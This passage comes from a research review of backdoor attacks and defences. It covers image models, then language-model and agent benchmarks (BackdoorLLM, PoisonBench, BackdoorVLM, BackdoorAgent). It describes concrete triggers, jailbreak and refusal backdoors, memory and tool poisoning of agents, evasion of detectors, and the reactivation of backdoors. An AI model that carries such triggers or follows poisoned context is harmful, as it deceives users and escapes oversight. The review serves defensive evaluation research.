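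A defence's performance also depends on the network architecture. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace leaves an ASR of about 7% on DenseNet-121 and about 51% on ViT-B/16. On MNIST, several defences that keep accuracy high on the three older designs reduce it severely on the transformer. Most tests in the literature use ResNets, which leaves a gap in the evidence relevant to large language models because they are transformers, though vision transformers also differ greatly from language models.

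### When a poisoning rate changes its meaning

In the runs by Abad and colleagues, Spectral Signatures left ASR on CIFAR-100 at 41% with the lowest poisoning rate and at 95% with the highest. These results contradict the common view, stated in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, that filters of this type are effective against many dirty-label and patch-style attacks.

Part of the disagreement may come from the number of classes. The filter searches each class for pictures that stand out, which works if the poisoned pictures are a minority there. In a dirty-label attack with a single target class, all the poisoned pictures are in that class. Poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 puts 500 mislabelled pictures beside about 5,000 genuine ones. On CIFAR-100, the same 1% puts 500 beside about 500. On ImageNet-1K, it puts more than 10,000 beside little more than 1,000, so the genuine pictures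 are the minority and the filter could remove them instead.

So moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1K changes at least two things. The dataset grows, and a fixed poisoning rate fills a larger share of the target class. A study that kept the number of poisoned pictures per class constant might find a smaller drop for this defence. It would also model a more plausible attacker, since even the lowest rate tested, 0.5%, means getting more than 5,000 poisoned pictures into ImageNet-1K.

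Abad and colleagues conclude that robustness declines as the poisoning rate rises. Their CIFAR-100 averages are more mixed than that:

| Defence | ASR at 0.5% poisoning | ASR at 20% poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| PDB | 34.3% | 20.7% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 25.0% |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7% | 17.5% |
| Scale-Up | 48.6% | 84.3% |
| Incompatibility Clustering | 55.9% | 95.1% |

The first three do better when the attacker poisons more of the data, the same pattern that Wu and colleagues found for several defences in BackdoorBench. Scale-Up and Incompatibility Clustering do worse. Scale-Up multiplies a picture's pixel values and checks whether the answer stays the same, and Incompatibility Clustering sorts the training data into groups that don't help each other to learn. Some of the rise in ASR under these two defences may only reflect stronger attacks, but the review averages undefended ASR over poisoning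 rates, so a reader can't subtract that effect.

### A score for consistency

To measure how well results carry over, Abad and colleagues propose the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). It compares a defence's ASR across datasets while the attack, network and poisoning rate stay the same. For each such experiment e, with D datasets:

mean(e) = (ASR on dataset 1 + … + ASR on dataset D) / D

score(e) = (|ASR on dataset 1 − mean(e)| + … + |ASR on dataset D − mean(e)|) / D

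MADS is the average of score(e) over all experiments. Suppose a defence leaves an ASR of 10% on MNIST, 40% on CIFAR-100 and 70% on ImageNet-1K. The mean ASR is 40%, the three values differ from it by 30, 0 and 30 percentage points, and the score is the average of those differences, 20. A defence with the same ASR on every dataset scores 0, the best possible result.

Most of the defences vary a lot on this measure, which is useful to know, but a useless defence can get a good score. One that destroys the model on every dataset can have an ASR near zero each time, and so a MADS near zero. One that does nothing can also score low. Without any defence, *BadNets* reaches an ASR of 99.9%, 97.4% and 79.7% on ResNet-18 for the three datasets. This gives a MADS of about 8, which counts as far more consistent than the defence in the example.

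Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB all had good MADS scores, close to zero. On ImageNet-1K, however, I-BAU leaves a clean accuracy of 1–2% and Trap and Replace about 14%. PDB has no results on that dataset, so its good score presumably comes from the two datasets on which it finished. Abad and colleagues point out that all three defences fail on ImageNet-1K, but a reader who saw only the ranking would pick them. MADS is safe to use only alongside clean accuracy and attack success rate, with unfinished runs marked as failures.

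### Time, chance and detectors

The runs that succeeded took more than 170 days of computing. Including preparation and failed attempts, the project used up a year's allowance for two accounts on Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer. PDB, Incompatibility Clustering and a method called AIBD did not finish in reasonable time on the largest data, and some other runs failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Such limits can go unnoticed for years when a method's designers test it only on CIFAR-10, particularly because so few papers report running time. ImageNet-1K is much smaller than the datasets used to train foundation models.

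Results also vary by chance. Abad and colleagues repeated one setting ten times, using *BadNets* on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. CA hardly changed, but ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences, so small differences between the defences' averages deserve little weight. This kind of noise cannot explain the very large gaps, such as NAD's fall from about 62% accuracy to 0.1%. In the undefended ImageNet-1K results, ResNet-18 reaches 57.7% accuracy when trained on clean data and about 64–65% when trained on poisoned data. Poisoning is unlikely to raise accuracy by six points, so something probably went wrong in the clean run.

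The review has less evidence on detectors, which report whether a model has a backdoor but don't remove it. Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and ran three detectors on them, but gave results only for MNIST and CIFAR-100. The detectors found successful *BadNets* and AdvDoor backdoors in different networks but missed Narcissus, and they did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on other designs.

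*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (August 2026) is a much larger study, covering more than 30,000 models, of detectors that need no clean examples. Earlier papers reported strong results for these detectors but rarely tried them on pretrained models. The researchers found that existing detectors fail on most pretrained models. They improved the methods, still found serious weaknesses, and then built a new detector that uses the speed at which training converges as a signal. It beat the existing ones, though they also describe backdoors that still escape detection. Pretraining is the condition that matters most to anyone who downloads a foundation model, so these results are more relevant to them than a drop in performance between two image datasets, although a pretrained model is not necessarily large.

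### How far the failures generalise

Like Wu and colleagues, Abad and colleagues did not tune each defence to the dataset, and they accept that their default settings probably understate what several defences can do. Some of the collapses on ImageNet-1K look like ones a different learning rate might prevent, and a company protecting an important model would surely try one before accepting an accuracy of 0.1%. The runs are good evidence that these methods don't work unchanged on a new dataset, but weaker evidence that nobody could make them work. Abad and colleagues also chose 16 defences out of 183, favouring methods with public code that was easy to run, so a better one may be among the rest.

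Some newer papers also test defences on larger datasets. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) reports tests on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, with both older networks and vision transformers. Its defence identifies the attacker's target class, then prunes the parts of the network most closely tied to it. However, the paper describes its nine main attacks as traditional.

The review's experiments are mostly a warning for foundation models. They show defence results failing to carry over even within image classification, between well-known datasets and networks that all have fewer than 150 million parameters. If a score on CIFAR-100 doesn't hold on ImageNet-1K, there is little reason to assume that it would hold on a model a hundred times larger with a different kind of output. But the experiments include no text or generated output, so they give no estimate of how any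 defence would do on a language model. Metasift's reversal is also a reason not to assume that the downward trend continues.

Defences that act on a model's weights or other parameters may be easier to move from images to text, since image and text networks both have weights but text networks have no pixels. The literature count by Abad and colleagues gives a small hint of this. Of the 140 defences they list as working with a single kind of data, such as images, 44% act on parameters, compared with 70% of the 20 that work with several kinds. However, the second figure comes from only 20 papers, and the pattern reflects where researchers tried their defences more than how well the defences worked there.

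## Tests against attackers who know the defence

BackdoorBench and the repeat tests by Abad and colleagues both evaluate defences against attacks chosen in advance. A real attacker can read about the defence first and then use an attack that neither includes.

### Why a benchmark score is a lower bound

Let L be the attacks in a benchmark and A all the attacks open to a given adversary. If everything in L is also in A, then for any one defence:

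highest ASR over L ≤ highest ASR over A

The highest attack score in the benchmark is a lower bound on the worst case, because an untested attack could score higher. A defender would want an upper bound, which no list of tested attacks can provide by itself.

Some suites include attacks that require control of the training process. An outsider who can only add a few pictures to a dataset doesn't have that control, so the benchmark's maximum could overstate the threat they pose.

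An invented example shows what averaging does. Two defences each face four listed attacks, and then one attack by somebody who knows the defence.

| Attack | ASR under defence A | ASR under defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Listed attack 1 | 1% | 8% |
| Listed attack 2 | 2% | 9% |
| Listed attack 3 | 3% | 11% |
| Listed attack 4 | 4% | 12% |
| Average of the four | 2.5% | 10% |
| Informed attack | 85% | 20% |

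A leaderboard average would report 2.5% for A and 10% for B, and rank A first. Against the informed attacker, A is much worse.

Adding the informed attack to the list only partly helps. The averages become 19% for A and 12% for B, which puts B ahead, but A still fails 85% of the time against an attacker who has studied it, and an average of 19% hides that. If the list had twenty attacks and the other nineteen still averaged 2.5% and 10%, the averages would be 6.6% and 10.5%. A would lead again, even though an attacker with one method that works has no reason to use the other nineteen.

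An adaptive test gives a more relevant lower bound on how well an attacker could do than a non-adaptive test does, but it is still only a lower bound, because the tester tries only a few ideas.

### When the designers write the test

Abad and colleagues report that about 58% of the defence papers in their review consider an adaptive attacker, but they add that considering one doesn't by itself show that a defence works. The result of such a test depends heavily on who designs the attack and how hard they try.

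*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* introduces both a defence and an attack designed to defeat it. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.99% without the defence and 0% with it. The 0% could mean that the defence is very strong, or that it is only fairly good and the attack missed its weak point.

Designers sometimes break their own defence and then argue that the attack is unrealistic. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a detector for language models that relies on a harmful test request, the probe. When the attacker knew the probe, the detector's AUROC on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 42%. AUROC is roughly the chance that the detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50%. The authors call this setting unrealistic because a defender could keep the probe secret and change it at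 random.

This reply is reasonable in principle, since cryptographers also assume that the attacker knows the method but not the key. But it changes the claim, and testing the revised claim requires an attacker who knows how defenders choose probes and prepares for many possible probes.

Defences that work against fixed attacks seem to weaken when attackers adapt to them. *TED-LaST* (2025), which presents a defence designed with adaptive attackers in mind, reports that several earlier methods for screening individual inputs, including STRIP, get worse at separating triggered inputs from clean ones under such attacks.

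### BadBone

A defence can also fail against a new attack that wasn't designed specifically to defeat it. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors in pretrained image models that users adapt by prompt learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a pattern of pixels to add to every picture. The backdoor responds only when the user has adapted the model and the trigger is present. With a ResNet50 adapted to CIFAR-10, ASR was 98.7%. In one test before adaptation, it was 0.10%, the same as for a clean model, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*.

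Yang and colleagues tested six published defences on six backdoored CIFAR-10 models, two versions of each of three networks. Neural Cleanse and ABS, which try to reconstruct a trigger, rated all six models clean. MNTD trains 50 classifiers to recognise backdoored models. Nearly all 50 flagged the two versions of one network, BiT-M-RN50, but only 2% to 40% flagged the four ResNets.

Three other defences try to remove the backdoor. On the ResNet50, neural attention distillation (NAD) left ASR at 99% and lowered accuracy by nine points. CLP removed a backdoor, but accuracy fell from 78% to 52%. D-BR failed to remove it and left accuracy at 14%, close to guessing among ten classes. CLP and D-BR were tested on only one model, and MNTD reliably caught one network, so the usual summary that most of the poisoned models passed six defences slightly overstates the attack's success.

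According to Help Net Security, the detectors judged the models clean because users scan a model before adapting it, while the backdoor is dormant. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues ran the three detectors on models they had already adapted. Only the trigger was missing, which detectors of this kind never have. The result is therefore worse for the detectors than the press account implies.

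The results are weaker evidence about real-world attacks. The attacker has to supply the model, the victim has to use prompt learning, and Help Net Security reports no record of the attack in deployed systems. The researchers also don't seem to have tuned the attack to any one of the six defences, so an attacker who did so might get better results.

### Stealth in three places

Different detectors look for backdoors in different places, so an attacker who knows the defence can choose where to hide one. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the traces that ten attacks leave in three "spaces". They measured how much the trigger changes the picture (input space) and how far triggered pictures separate from clean ones inside the network (feature space). They also looked for a few parts of the network that carry most of the backdoor (parameter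 space).

They compared the measures across 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate on ResNet-18, using rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means that two measures put the attacks in the same order, 0 means that the orders are unrelated, and −1 means that they are reversed. These are the averages within each dataset:

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Input with input | 0.69 |
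| Feature with feature | 0.61 |
| Parameter with parameter | 0.50 |
| Feature with parameter | 0.42 |
| Input with feature | −0.09 |
| Input with parameter | −0.28 |

Measures of the same space agree only moderately, and an evaluator can infer almost nothing about the traces inside the network from how visible a trigger is. If anything, attacks that change the image less tend to leave more traces in the parameters.

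No attack left the smallest traces in all three spaces. BppAttack left the smallest in the input, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the parameters. Abad and colleagues had described Grond as stealthy in all three, but it ranked near the 42nd percentile in its worst space.

An attack can also leave few traces because it failed. Adap-Patch, for example, had an ASR below 1% in some settings, so there was hardly a backdoor to find. Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated the rankings without the 15 combinations whose ASR was under 60%, and again without the 25 under 80%. The same three attacks came first, but under the stricter cut-off the top attacks in the feature and parameter rankings each had only one combination left.

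They also ran ten defences, and found that evading a defence was associated mainly with leaving small traces in the space that the defence examines. A benchmark whose attacks all leave large traces in one space will therefore overstate how well any defence that examines that space works. Publishing a list of stealth measures doesn't fix this permanently because, as they point out, attackers can optimise against any fixed benchmark. Their parameter measures apply only to convolutional networks, so they can't be used on language models without changes.

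### Backdoors that came back

A low ASR after a defence may mean that the backdoor is gone, or only that the usual trigger no longer activates it. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) checked this on backdoored models from BackdoorBench that five defences had apparently cleaned. They trained the models for five more passes over 1,000 pictures, a few of them poisoned.

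The backdoors returned quickly. ASR recovered to about 82% on average after adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), the method that had stood out in BackdoorBench's 2022 results, and to about 85% after FST, another leading method. Models that had never had a backdoor stayed at a low ASR after the same training. This shows that the extra training was too brief to plant a new backdoor, so something must have remained from the old one.

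The attack success rate also stayed low in backdoored models that the researchers had cleaned by fine-tuning on pictures with the real trigger and correct labels. A defender could rarely do this, because they would need to know the trigger, but the result shows that lasting removal is possible.

Min and colleagues accept that many attackers could not realistically retrain a cleaned model, because that requires access to its weights. But they report reactivating backdoors by changing only the inputs. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) also found dormant backdoors in defended models, including models that combine images and text. Its method works less well when the defender adds noise to each query.

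### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A better detector could, in principle, fix all of these failures, but theoretical work shows that for some models a good enough detector need not exist, provided that certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. They prove one result for a black-box detector, which can only submit inputs and see outputs, and a stronger one for a white-box detector, which sees all the weights.

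Three later papers extend the white-box result. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers models that have been obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that they still run but nobody can work out how. The other two are *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

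| Result | Models covered | Detector | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier | Black-box | Secure digital signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random Fourier feature models (simple classifiers built on random features of the input) and ReLU networks with one hidden layer | White-box | Certain lattice and graph problems are hard |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Obfuscated neural networks and language models | White-box | One-way functions and a very strong form of obfuscation exist |
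| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers | White-box | A statistical problem, Sparse PCA, is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep feedforward networks with a fixed random first layer and limits on the later ones | White-box | Nothing for undetectability; lattice problems are hard, for the attacker's advantage |

None of the white-box proofs covers a large language model trained and released in the ordinary way. The obfuscation result comes closest, but it requires the honest model to be obfuscated too, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe such constructions as far from practical. Their backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which is different from letting an attacker choose the label.

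The proof by Choudhary and colleagues concerns the most realistic models, but it compares the backdoored classifier with a clean one that has random noise added to its weights. They argue that a sound detector must accept the noisy version because it gives the same answers as the original, but a cautious platform might prefer to reject both the noisy and the backdoored versions. In their experiments, three existing detectors did little better than guessing, and the attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.5 to 8.5 points.

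In all these results the attacker trains the model or alters its weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who can only poison labelled data can't get the same protection. If a model can learn the rule that identifies triggers from some number of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same training, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction of the secret rule both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn and stayed at chance when it was hard.

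However, the defender in this argument already has examples of the trigger, and getting them is often the hardest part. The result is about working out the rule, and doesn't show that anyone would notice the backdoor. How well detectors work on real language models has to be tested, because neither kind of proof settles it.

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Goldwasser and colleagues consider verifying the training process, training the model a little more, and adding noise to its inputs. Each has limits. For instance, their signature-based backdoors can survive further training, and an attacker who knows the type of noise can prepare for it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) adapts another approach from programs that correct themselves. If a program adds numbers wrongly on 15% of inputs, one can split each sum into random parts, repeat this several times and take the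 majority answer, without knowing which inputs it gets wrong.

### The case for keeping fixed tests

Adaptive tests take a lot of time and work. The repeat tests by Abad and colleagues took months of computing even with ready-made attacks, and for an adaptive test somebody must also study each defence and design an attack for it. The results are also hard to compare. If a skilled outside team gets 85% ASR against one defence and the designers of another get 0% against their own, we can't tell from those figures which defence is better.

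Passing a hard test also doesn't guarantee passing an easy one. Abad and colleagues found that *BadNets*, the oldest and simplest attack in their set, still had an attack success rate of 93.8% against Incompatibility Clustering. A fixed suite of attacks catches such failures cheaply and gives the same result whoever runs it, so it makes sense to run one before paying an expert to attack the defence.

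### What holds without an adaptive test

Benchmark results give only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, so a defence's failures are more informative than its successes. One listed attack that beats a defence under conditions an attacker could create is enough to show that the defence is inadequate in that setting. Demonstrations that an attack is possible also remain valid, and so do comparisons between defences if the claim is limited to the attacks tested.

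Good scores against fixed attacks also mean more when the attacker can't adapt. Someone who poisoned a web page in 2023 couldn't have designed the poison to evade a defence invented in 2026, though it may still differ from every attack tested. Anyone who starts after the defence is published can design around it, so a low ASR on a leaderboard doesn't show how well the defence would hold in the worst case.

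## Benchmarks for language models and agents

In nearly all the tests so far, the planted behaviour is mislabelling an image. Language models write text and agents act on it, so researchers needed new benchmarks for both. These benchmarks use models much closer to those laboratories deploy, but they often keep practices from image research, such as fixed attacks and high poisoning rates.

### From labels to agents

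Backdoor benchmarks for language models began with text classifiers, which required little change in method. An attacker can backdoor a film review classifier by adding a phrase to some positive reviews and relabeling them negative. Cui, Yuan and colleagues published a benchmark of such attacks in 2022, the same year as BackdoorBench. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, still uses one trigger from the Cui and Yuan benchmark and another from a 2019 attack on text classifiers.

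Benchmarks for generated text followed in 2024. That June, *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) noted that attacks often target fine-tuning. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), released in August, was one of the first broad suites for language models. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), released in October, covers preference learning, and *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers diffusion models, which generate images.

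In February 2024, *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024) pointed out that an agent's intermediate steps give attackers many more possible aims. There was no common framework for attacks on agents until January 2026, when Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing attacks on the same four tasks in *BackdoorAgent*.

### What changes when the output is text

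With no label to change, the attacker writes a whole response and pairs it with a triggered prompt. Fine-tuning on the mixture then minimises

loss on clean examples + λ × loss on poisoned examples

where the loss measures how far the model is from producing the response in the training data. An attacker who controls the training can raise λ to make the poison count for more. One who only supplies data has to accept λ = 1, because the developer's training treats every example alike.

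Each suite also needs its own way to judge free text. Fu and colleagues use a reward model trained to predict how people would rate an answer. Feng and colleagues give each agent task its own check, such as unit tests for code.

The attack success rate without a trigger also matters more for language models than for image classifiers. A good image classifier rarely mistakes a ship for an airplane, but many chat models comply with some harmful requests even without a backdoor. A high attack success rate on harmful requests may therefore have little to do with the backdoor.

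*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, counts the examples in a prompt as a place to attack, in addition to the stages of training.

### BackdoorLLM

The suite has eight attacks in four families. Li and colleagues used them in more than 200 experiments on models with 1.1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and presented the finished version at NeurIPS 2025.

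Five of the eight attacks poison fine-tuning data, and they differ mainly in the trigger. BadNets, named after the image attack, inserts the word "BadMagic" at a random place in the prompt. VPI puts "Discussing OpenAI" at the start, and Sleeper puts "Current year: 2024" there. MTBA picks one of these three triggers for each prompt, and CTBA inserts all three.

The planted behaviours include insulting the user (classed in the suite as "sentiment steering"), refusing an ordinary request, and jailbreaking, which means complying with a harmful request the model should refuse. For jailbreaking, the training set holds 400 harmful requests with the trigger and a harmful answer, and 400 without the trigger and with a safe answer, a poisoning rate of 50%. Li and colleagues trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the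 original ones unchanged.

These are the averages over the five attacks, recalculated from the individual results because some of the printed averages contain errors:

| Model | Steering ASR | Refusal ASR | Jailbreak ASR | Backdoored model, harmful requests without trigger | Original model, harmful requests without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 33% | 84% | 84% | 34% | 21% |
| Llama-2-13B | 57% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 11% |
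| Llama-3-8B | 49% | 82% | 84% | 36% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 85% | 89% | 58% | 84% |

Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B have similar jailbreak scores, but the attack adds much more harm on Llama-2-13B, where the trigger raises compliance with harmful requests from 10% to 90%. Mistral-7B complied with 84% of harmful requests before the attack, so an attack success rate of 89% adds very little harm. Fine-tuning lowered its compliance without the trigger to 58%, presumably because half of the examples taught it to give safe answers.

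The best trigger depends on the behaviour. Sleeper succeeded only 5% to 13% of the time at steering, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because a number such as "2024" isn't distinctive enough for a large model to learn. That can't be the full explanation, since the same trigger produced refusals 93% of the time on Llama-2-13B and jailbreaks at least 79% of the time on all four models.

In further jailbreak tests with BadNets, Sleeper and VPI, ASR was 84% to 100% on Qwen-7B and 81% to 86% on Llama-70B, so the larger model offered no clear protection. Some of these scores may be based on very few prompts. ASRs of 84.21% and 89.47% match 16/19 and 17/19, and neither is possible with the stated 120 prompts. Increasing the number of poisoned examples from 100 to 400 raised BadNets' ASR only slightly, from 83% to 88%.

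The weight-poisoning attack, BadEdit, changes a model's weights directly and needs only 13 to 23 examples. When it edited models to label film reviews as negative, the attack success rate was 99.5% on GPT-2, 89% on Llama-2-7B and 61% on Llama-3-8B, using prompts without worked examples. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models resist the attack better. But the two Llama models are almost the same size, and with worked examples in the prompt, the rate was lower on Llama-2-7B (65%) than on Llama-3-8B (71%). Differences in training or architecture could explain the results as much as size does.

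Hidden-state steering changes a model's activations while it runs. The attacker adds a vector computed from the difference between the activations for a clean answer and those for a harmful one. Li and colleagues call this ineffective for jailbreaking more capable models, because Llama-2-13B complied with 25% of open-ended requests under the attack and 28% without it. But when the same model had to choose between two answers, the attack raised compliance from 25% to 98%. The safer conclusion is that the attack's success depends heavily on prompt format.

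Chain-of-thought attacks target models that write out their reasoning. BadChain puts worked examples containing "@_@" into the prompt, each with an added step that multiplies the correct answer by 2.1. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the results were:

| Model | Normal accuracy | Added step appears | Exact wrong answer the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21% | 83% | 9% |
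| Llama-2-13B | 34% | 81% | 16% |
| Llama-2-70B | 50% | 95% | 39% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52% | 96% | 45% |
| Llama-3-70B | 89% | 99% | 84% |

The last column rises with ability partly because the model has to solve the problem correctly before it can multiply the result by 2.1. Even the weakest model copies the added step most of the time. The pattern is less regular on other tasks. On common-sense questions, for example, Llama-2-70B was less vulnerable than Llama-2-13B. BadChain is a backdoor only in a loose sense, because it plants nothing in the model and the attacker has to control the prompt.

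### Defences that only stop one behaviour

Li and colleagues tested seven defences against the data-poisoning attacks, all on Llama-2-7B. The table covers six. The seventh, which used GPT-4 to detect prompts containing a trigger, did poorly.

| Defence | What it does | Refusal ASR | Jailbreak ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84% | 84% |
| Fine-tuning | Trains on 100 clean examples | 38% | 84% |
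| Quantisation | Stores the weights less precisely | 82% | 83% |
| Pruning | Removes half of the weights | 27% | 86% |
| Decoding | Changes how randomly the model picks tokens | 18% | 84% |
| CROW | Trains the model's layers to behave consistently under small disturbances | 5% | 86% |
| CleanGen | Replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes | 0.1% | 42% |

Only CleanGen makes a real difference to the jailbreak attack success rate, lowering it from the 84% in the main jailbreak results to 42%. That isn't far above the 34% at which the same backdoored models comply without any trigger. The original table gives the rate without a defence as 96%, which would make every method look somewhat useful, but that row repeats the paper's results for sentiment classification, apparently by mistake.

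Testing a defence on only one behaviour is risky. CROW nearly eliminates forced refusals but does nothing about jailbreaks, so a paper that reported only the refusal results would be accurate but quite misleading. Li and colleagues explain that forced refusals all use much the same sentence, which gives a defence a stable pattern to remove, while harmful answers vary with the request. They also suspect that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

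### PoisonBench

Preference learning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Fu and colleagues poisoned datasets of such pairs and used them to train 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one attack, they appended the trigger "What do you think?" to the prompt and rewrote the better answer to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. In the other, they added the same trigger and swapped which answer was marked as better, so that the model learned to prefer the one that was less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions. They poisoned 3% of one dataset (about 4,800 pairs) and 5% of another (about 3,100).

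For the first attack, their score is

attack success = frequency of mentions with the trigger − frequency in a model trained on clean data

Subtracting the clean rate avoids the problem with Mistral-7B in BackdoorLLM. Averaged over the four subjects, attack success ranged from 0.7 points on Yi-1.5-9B to 82 on Qwen-1.5-14B. Model size doesn't explain the range. In the Qwen-2.5 series, attack success was 8, 29, 16, 31, 78 and 54 points, in order of size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

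A low attack score may only mean that the benchmark used a weak trigger. The Tesla attack on Llama-3-8B scored 6 with the trigger "What do you think?", 94 with "energy saving mode" and 97 with "SUDO". Testing only the first trigger would have made the model look robust to an attack that works with the other two. Phrases that don't fit the conversation seem easier to learn as triggers.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate, r, and fitted a line to the logarithm of the frequency of mentions, f. For Tesla on Llama-3-8B, the fit is

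log f = 143.37r − 7.41

Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about four. By this formula, a poison rate of 0.1% gives only about 15% more mentions than no poison, and without poison the mentions appear in fewer than one answer in a thousand. This suggests that a minimal amount of poison cannot change a model substantially, contrary to the paper's interpretation of the fourfold increase.

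Some triggers worked without an exact match. Fu and colleagues trained models to be less helpful when the prompt gave the year as 2024 or 2025, and normally helpful when it gave 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was 63 for 2020 and 28 for 2026, though neither year was in the training data. They connect this to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and differently afterwards. But the poisoned examples taught this rule directly, so the result shows that a model can generalise a trigger but is little evidence of whether it would develop such a rule by itself. The backdoor triggered by "What do you think?" was much weaker when the phrase was reworded, with attack success on helpfulness falling from 48 to between 2 and 19.

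Attack success also depends on which stage of training is poisoned. When Fu and colleagues moved the poison from preference learning to the earlier stage of supervised fine-tuning, attack success on the small model Phi-2 rose from 4 to 86. They kept preference learning for the benchmark partly because attacks on supervised fine-tuning succeeded too easily to show differences between models.

The defences tested were impractical or ineffective. Keeping only the top 10% of the data, as ranked by an automatic filter, cut the loss of helpfulness on Llama-3-8B from 48 points to 8, but meant discarding the other 90%. Two removal methods worked almost completely, but one requires knowing the trigger and the other requires the poisoned data. Llama Guard, which screens answers for safety, had almost no effect on helpfulness, probably because unhelpful answers aren't unsafe.

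### BackdoorVLM

*BackdoorVLM* tests 12 attacks on two 7-billion-parameter vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The planted behaviours are refusing, adding an advertisement or other text to the answer, jailbreaking, swapping one concept for another, and describing a picture the attacker chose instead of the real one. The clean training set has 20,000 examples, and the main tests poison about 1% of them.

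Text triggers worked almost perfectly at that rate, except in attacks meant to swap concepts. The square patch from image research worked less well. For forced refusals, its ASR was 0% on LLaVA and 5% on Qwen, while Blended, which alters the whole image, reached 97% and 64%. Raising the poisoning rate to 5% increased the patch's ASR on LLaVA to 99%.

In this suite, the most common trigger in the image literature looks either harmless or nearly perfect, depending on a few hundred examples. When attacks combined a phrase with a picture pattern, the models usually learned only the phrase. For forced refusals, the phrase alone set off the backdoor nearly every time, and the pattern alone never did. The suite includes no defences.

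### BackdoorAgent

An agent works in a loop in which it plans, looks things up in its memory, uses a tool, and adds the results to the text it reads at the next step. Poisoned content at one stage can therefore affect later stages. Feng and colleagues insert a trigger at the planning, memory or tool-use stage and record every step that follows. The four tasks are answering questions, writing code, using websites and driving, and the attacker's aims include deleting a database, buying the wrong item and making a car stop suddenly.

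With a GPT model, the trigger persisted in 44% of planning attacks, 78% of memory attacks and 60% of tool attacks. The trigger may have persisted most often in memory attacks because the agent can retrieve the same poisoned text repeatedly.

The success rates vary too much for an average to be useful. BadChain succeeded in 1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's coding runs and 97% of its web runs, but in 61% of GPT-4o-mini's coding runs and 0% of its web runs. A company that tested its agent on only one of these tasks would learn very little about the agent's vulnerability on the other.

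The accuracy figures are hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues say they measured ASR and task accuracy on the same triggered runs. In question answering, the attacker wants a wrong answer, so the two figures should add up to at most 100%. But under PoisonedRAG, which plants false documents in the agent's memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an ASR of 67% and an accuracy of 77%. Either the figures come from different runs or some answers count as both correct and wrong.

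The attacks on the commercial models all happen at run time. The researchers couldn't retrain Claude or Gemini, so they altered the software around the models. These results are useful for anyone building an agent, but they aren't evidence that somebody could plant a backdoor in a commercial model's weights.

### Which gaps have closed

| | BackdoorBench | BackdoorLLM | PoisonBench | BackdoorVLM | BackdoorAgent |
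|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | Under 150 million | 1.1 to 70 billion, mostly 7 to 13 billion | 0.5 to 32 billion | 7 billion | Mostly undisclosed; one model with 235 billion |
| Stage attacked | Training on one labelled task | Fine-tuning, weights, activations or prompt | Preference learning, with a test of fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on pictures and text | Planning, memory or tools at run time |
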